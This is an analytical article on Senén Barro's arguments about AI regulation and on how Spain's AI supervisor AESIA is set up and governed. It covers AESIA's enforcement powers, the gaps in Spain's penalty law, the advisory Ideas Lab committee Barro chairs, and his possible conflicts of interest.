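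The facts largely support his view. Companies now release most of the leading models and make most of the investment in infrastructure. University groups usually can't afford to test their ideas on the largest models. Companies' share of the witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI also rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, while the share of academics fell from 26% to 15%.

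Barro wants the law to limit de facto monopolies and adequately protect intellectual and industrial property, though he admits that regulation alone won't reverse the situation. Limiting monopolies would require going beyond traditional EU competition law, which punishes companies for abusing a dominant position but doesn't forbid them to have one. The Digital Markets Act goes further by imposing duties on the largest platforms in advance. Apple blamed that act for its delay, so Barro's remedy for concentration has a drawback too.

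Intellectual property law helps less reliably, because patents and copyrights are themselves exclusive rights. Inventors in the United States and China obtained about 224,000 AI patents in the ten years to 2024, more than four times as many as everyone else, so stronger patents would mostly protect the companies already ahead. Copyright could restrain developers who train on other people's work without permission, but a company like OpenAI can pay publishers for licences, while a small public project may not be able to. Barro knows this problem from the Galician models his centre builds with the Galician language institute in a project called Nós. He says keeping the training texts within the law is one of their greatest concerns.

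Regulation can also increase market concentration. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. A week after it did, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Barro praises the GDPR and opposes concentration, but he doesn't discuss the possibility that the GDPR increases it.

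### One set of rules for many countries

Barro does see a danger in many divergent regulations. He quotes a Spanish proverb that a house with two doors is hard to guard, and adds that dozens of doors would be much worse. People who want to evade the law can look for the country with the weakest rules, while honest companies must meet different requirements in each place they sell. He gives the example of data protection laws, which vary so much between countries that they affect how developers can train and use AI systems.

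He would like bodies such as the UN and the OECD to build agreement on the most important subjects, including autonomous weapons, the manipulation of behaviour and fake news that undermines democracies. Lawyers can help, he says, by inspiring similar laws in different countries. This sometimes happens without a treaty. He notes that California followed the EU in passing a privacy law, and the AI Act took its definition of AI from the OECD.

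He cites the ban on biological weapons and the Paris Agreement on climate change as proof that wider agreement is possible. Both are weaker precedents than he suggests. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan for verification. The ban was also comparatively easy to accept because many governments doubted that biological weapons had much military use. Few governments have that doubt about AI, and companies earn a great deal of money from it.

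The Paris Agreement is closer to what Barro describes, with common principles that each country adapts to its own situation. Each government sets its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Even if every country stayed in, an AI treaty on this model would do little for trade. Governments would share a goal but keep writing different laws, so a company that sells in fifty countries would still have to follow fifty sets of rules.

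Diplomacy on AI has run into the same difficulty. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. In Paris in February 2025, some 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Barro's more practical suggestion is international technical standards, like those of the engineers' association IEEE. Companies can adopt such standards even while their governments disagree, and they have a reason to, because a product built to one specification is cheaper to sell abroad.

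## Who should shape and supervise the rules, and what is his part in Spain's AESIA?

Barro thinks that lawyers and AI researchers should shape the rules together, because nobody can write or apply useful rules without understanding the technology. He now chairs an advisory committee at AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, which gives him a formal place to bring the two groups together. The committee can make recommendations but cannot inspect or fine anyone. AESIA formally has both powers, although Spain still hasn't passed a law on penalties under the EU AI Act.

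### What lawyers and researchers should know

Barro Ameneiro thinks AI researchers and lawyers must each know enough of the other's field to understand one another. He considers the Spanish saying that a shoemaker should stick to his shoes bad advice in AI, and says that even a shoe designer would do well to talk to podiatrists as well as suppliers. He wants lawyers and ethicists in AI projects from the start, when they can still help to find and reduce risks. His centre works with legal scholars in Santiago and Valencia on the texts and recordings used to train its Galician models.

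He also wants lawyers to ask researchers which algorithms a system uses, what data went into it, how well it performs and where it is vulnerable. He is convinced that most researchers would gladly answer. But many can't, because a professor who can explain how language models work in general usually doesn't know what data a company used to train a particular one, and the company may prefer not to say. Someone therefore needs the legal power to demand an answer, and the Act gives national authorities that power over high-risk systems. They can require the documentation and the training data and, if these and their own tests are not enough, the source code. They need staff who can understand what they receive, so Barro's argument applies to supervisors as much as to legislators.

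Barro thinks universities have far to go, and he gives his own, Santiago, as an example. It began teaching a degree in AI in 2022, but the course on the legal side of AI is optional and worth three credits, compared with 240 for a standard Spanish degree. He thinks three credits are too few, but accepts that the degree has a lot to cover. He is more worried that students can skip the course altogether. He wants engineers to realise that their decisions have to fit within a legal and ethical framework, though he doesn't expect them to know the legislation in depth. Three credits mean roughly 75 to 90 hours of work, which is enough to learn why software that ranks job applicants is high-risk and a spam filter isn't. A compulsory course of this size would take up little more than 1% of the degree.

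He asks law schools for the same effort. Every law student should learn enough to interpret the rules on AI, some should specialise, and practising lawyers should have online courses, workshops and professional certificates.

### AI literacy in the Act

Barro also wants lawyers to help inform the public. He complains about self-appointed gurus, some predicting that a superintelligence will annihilate humanity and others promising that AI will solve every problem, including death. In support of his appeal, he says the Act itself seeks AI literacy for the population.

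This overstates what the Act requires. Its literacy duty, in Article 4, covers the staff of providers and deployers, and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. It doesn't oblige anyone to teach students or the general public. For the public, the Act has only softer provisions. For example, the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, has the task of helping the Commission promote awareness.

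The duty is also weaker than when Barro wrote, because the Digital Omnibus requires companies only to support their staff's understanding of AI, not to ensure it. The Commission had proposed weakening it further, so that governments would only encourage companies to act. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 4 and leaves any penalty to national law. A bank whose employees use credit-scoring software still has to do something to train them, but an inspector would struggle to prove that it had done too little. Universities will have to provide the compulsory law course that Barro wants.

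### How Spain set up its agency

Spain's government approved the statute of AESIA, its AI supervisor, on 22 August 2023, almost a year before the EU AI Act entered into force. According to the statute's preamble (BOE, *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto*, 2023), Spain wanted to prepare for the duties in the draft Act. In the meantime, the agency would supervise companies that volunteered, partly through quality seals.

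The government had chosen A Coruña as the agency's home in December 2022, from 16 candidates and on the unanimous advice of a consultative commission. According to ESMARTCITY, a Spanish news site on urban technology, it chose the city because it wanted to move public bodies out of Madrid and valued the international projects of research centres at Galician universities. It also hoped to attract researchers from Galicia and northern Portugal, and to use the region for work on AI in Spanish and Spain's other official languages. Barro's centre does both research and language technology work. AESIA and its location were settled by the time of his talk, but his article mentions neither.

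AESIA's staff worked from home at first. The Ministry for Digital Transformation's *The AESIA begins its on-site activity in the city of A Coruña* (2025) reports that they moved into a temporary office in February 2025, while work continued on La Terraza, the building the city had provided.

AESIA has its own legal personality and manages its own affairs, but it belongs to the digital ministry. The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI is its president and chairs a governing council of nine. Four more members represent the same ministry, and the finance and industry ministries have one each. The agency's director and an outside AI expert fill the last two seats. The digital ministry therefore has at least five of the nine votes.

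That ministry also promotes AI, and the statute requires AESIA both to supervise AI systems and to stimulate the market for innovative ones. These jobs are compatible when AESIA helps a start-up understand its duties, but they conflict when it has to investigate a system that the ministry has paid for or that another part of the government uses. The statute provides for technical independence, and the Act requires national authorities to be impartial, but a council with this majority gives the agency little protection from a minister who wants an investigation dropped.

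### What AESIA can enforce

AESIA's *Información Institucional* lists inspection, verification and sanctions under the Act among the agency's functions. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reports that AESIA has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, when the Act's main penalty rules began to apply.

"Full power" is probably too strong, because the Act tells each member state to lay down its own rules on penalties and Spain has not done so. Spanish authorities can normally punish someone only under a rule that has the rank of a law, and AESIA's statute is a government decree. The agency could answer that the Act, as an EU regulation, applies directly and already defines the prohibited practices and the maximum fines. Until a court settles the question, any company that AESIA fines has an obvious ground for appeal.

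A bill on the good use and governance of AI was meant to fill the gap. In June, ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that parliament had published the text and that the bill worried Spain's highest data protection authority. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez then called a general election for 29 November, according to López-Carrasco's *Qué pasa con las leyes pendientes tras convocarse elecciones* (2026). Caballero's *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (2026) includes AI regulation among the measures that would not pass as a result.

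The next government will have to present a new bill or find a faster route, as Spain did in 2018. When the GDPR took effect that May, Spain had not yet passed its new data protection law, and in July the government issued an emergency decree-law on inspections and penalties.

The present division of powers looks like this:

| Task | Who can act |
|---|---|
| Advice, training and test environments for new systems | AESIA, already |
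| Fines for prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules | AESIA, but without a Spanish law on penalties |
| Checks on high-risk systems | AESIA and authorities for particular sectors, once the duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | The European Commission |
| Medicines and medical devices | The health ministry and the medicines agency keep their existing powers |
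| Labour law | The labour ministry and its inspectorate keep their existing powers |
| Personal data | The data protection agency |

The government's first draft of the bill, from March 2025, would have divided the work further. For example, it put the data protection agency in charge of biometric systems and the judiciary's governing body in charge of AI in the courts.

Several authorities can already be involved in a single case. Suppose a call centre uses software to detect anger in its operators' voices. The Act prohibits emotion recognition at work, so AESIA could investigate. The data protection agency could fine the company for misusing personal data, and the labour inspectorate could examine how the monitoring affects working conditions. The operators could complain to any of the three authorities, but the company might face three different interpretations of the rules. Barro warns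 about this kind of uncertainty between countries, but it can also arise within a single country.

### The Ideas Lab

AESIA presented its Ideas Lab in A Coruña on 9 April 2026. *AESIA launches its AI Ideas Lab and names AI's legal priorities* (2026), by the Spanish law firm ECIJA, lists the Lab's first four subjects as deepfakes and disinformation, bias and digital violence against women, the protection of minors, and the labour market. According to AESIA's *The Laboratory*, the Lab's mission is to anticipate, analyse and evaluate the effects of AI so as to promote its ethical and safe use.

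Barro said that the Lab "acts as the intelligence of artificial intelligence itself", CiTIUS reported, a phrase close to the Lab's official slogan, and that the committee contributes a "human and humanistic perspective". In his article he had called for more specific legal measures, such as clear liability and limits on monopolies. The Lab's first subjects include neither of these, but they do include disinformation, which his article described as a danger to democracy.

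CiTIUS puts the number of specialists at around thirty. The list of members in La Moncloa's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* has 27 names, including Barro's:

| Sector | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 9 | Barro, the philosopher Daniel Innerarity |
| Public bodies | 6 | The data protection agency, the OECD, UNESCO |
| Business | 5 | The employers' confederation CEOE, the technology association Ametic |
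| Social organisations | 7 | The trade unions CCOO and UGT, the consumer group CECU |

This is close to the mix of disciplines that Barro asked for in 2024, and no technology company has a seat of its own. Members serve for one year, and the full committee has to meet only once a year. Under the rules in La Moncloa's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio*, the committee advises on the Lab's strategy and proposes experts for working groups. Its reports are not binding. The chair's one fairly important power is over the working groups that write the Lab's main documents, which need his agreement to form.

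Members may also write shorter analysis notes on any subject they choose, but the Lab's management, which includes the secretary of state and AESIA's director general, has to approve the final version. AESIA says the committee follows principles of independence, rigour and transparency. Yet if a member wrote a note criticising the agency's record on inspections, the people responsible for that record would decide whether to publish it under the Lab's name.

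At least one group, on women and AI, was at work by the summer. AESIA set it up with Spain's Institute for Women to tackle gender-based violence that uses technology and to help remove gender bias from AI systems. University of Deusto's *Deusto takes part in the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial* (2026) reported in July that the group had recently met again. It is too early to judge the Lab by its recommendations.

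Barro's committee can advise AESIA but can't order it to start or stop an investigation. For example, from 2 December 2026 a new provision of the Act bans AI for making sexual images of people without their consent. A working group could study how pupils use such apps against classmates and recommend that AESIA pursue the companies behind them, but only an authority can open a case, demand documents and impose a fine.

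### An adviser who also comments

Barro is well placed to tell AESIA whether a requirement is technically realistic. For instance, if officials wanted developers to show which training texts led a chatbot to a particular answer, someone who builds language models could explain how hard that is. The post also gives him regular access to the officials who supervise AI in Spain, which should make his public comments better informed.

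His role as an adviser to AESIA also makes those comments less independent. He has a reason to be gentle if the agency performs badly, so readers of his articles should know about the role. This concern doesn't apply to his case for binding law, which he made two years before the Lab existed.

His centre, CiTIUS, depends partly on public money. The EU co-funds it through a regional programme for Galicia, over which AESIA has no influence. The Nós project on the Galician language, which the centre helps to run, is more closely connected to AESIA because it has received funds from the digital ministry. Such links are common in Spanish AI research, and disclosing them is more practical than banning advisers with public funding, which would exclude most of the people who know the subject.

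His companies could create a more specific conflict of interest. Fundación Bankinter's *Senén Barro* describes him as a founding partner of Situm and InVerbis. InVerbis analyses how work moves through an organisation, and the labour market is one of the Lab's subjects. If he still holds shares, he should let other members advise on software that monitors employees.

The committee has too little power for any of this to distort enforcement much. The government may have more to gain, since respected members give AESIA credibility whether or not it takes their advice. Barro made a similar complaint about companies that set up ethics committees without accepting real constraints. The Act binds companies whatever his committee recommends, but AESIA has no obligation to listen to the committee.

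In a September 2026 interview reported in Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026), AESIA's director general, Alberto Gago, denied that AI was out of control and called for more transparency and responsibility. He wants transparency in order to build trust, according to Economía Digital's *El director de la Aesia* (2026). Barro also wants AI that people can trust and has little patience with prophets of doom, but he asks for legal limits too. He gives the example of a chatbot used by people with psychological problems. Transparency alone would not be enough there, since someone who knows she is talking to a machine can still follow its bad advice.
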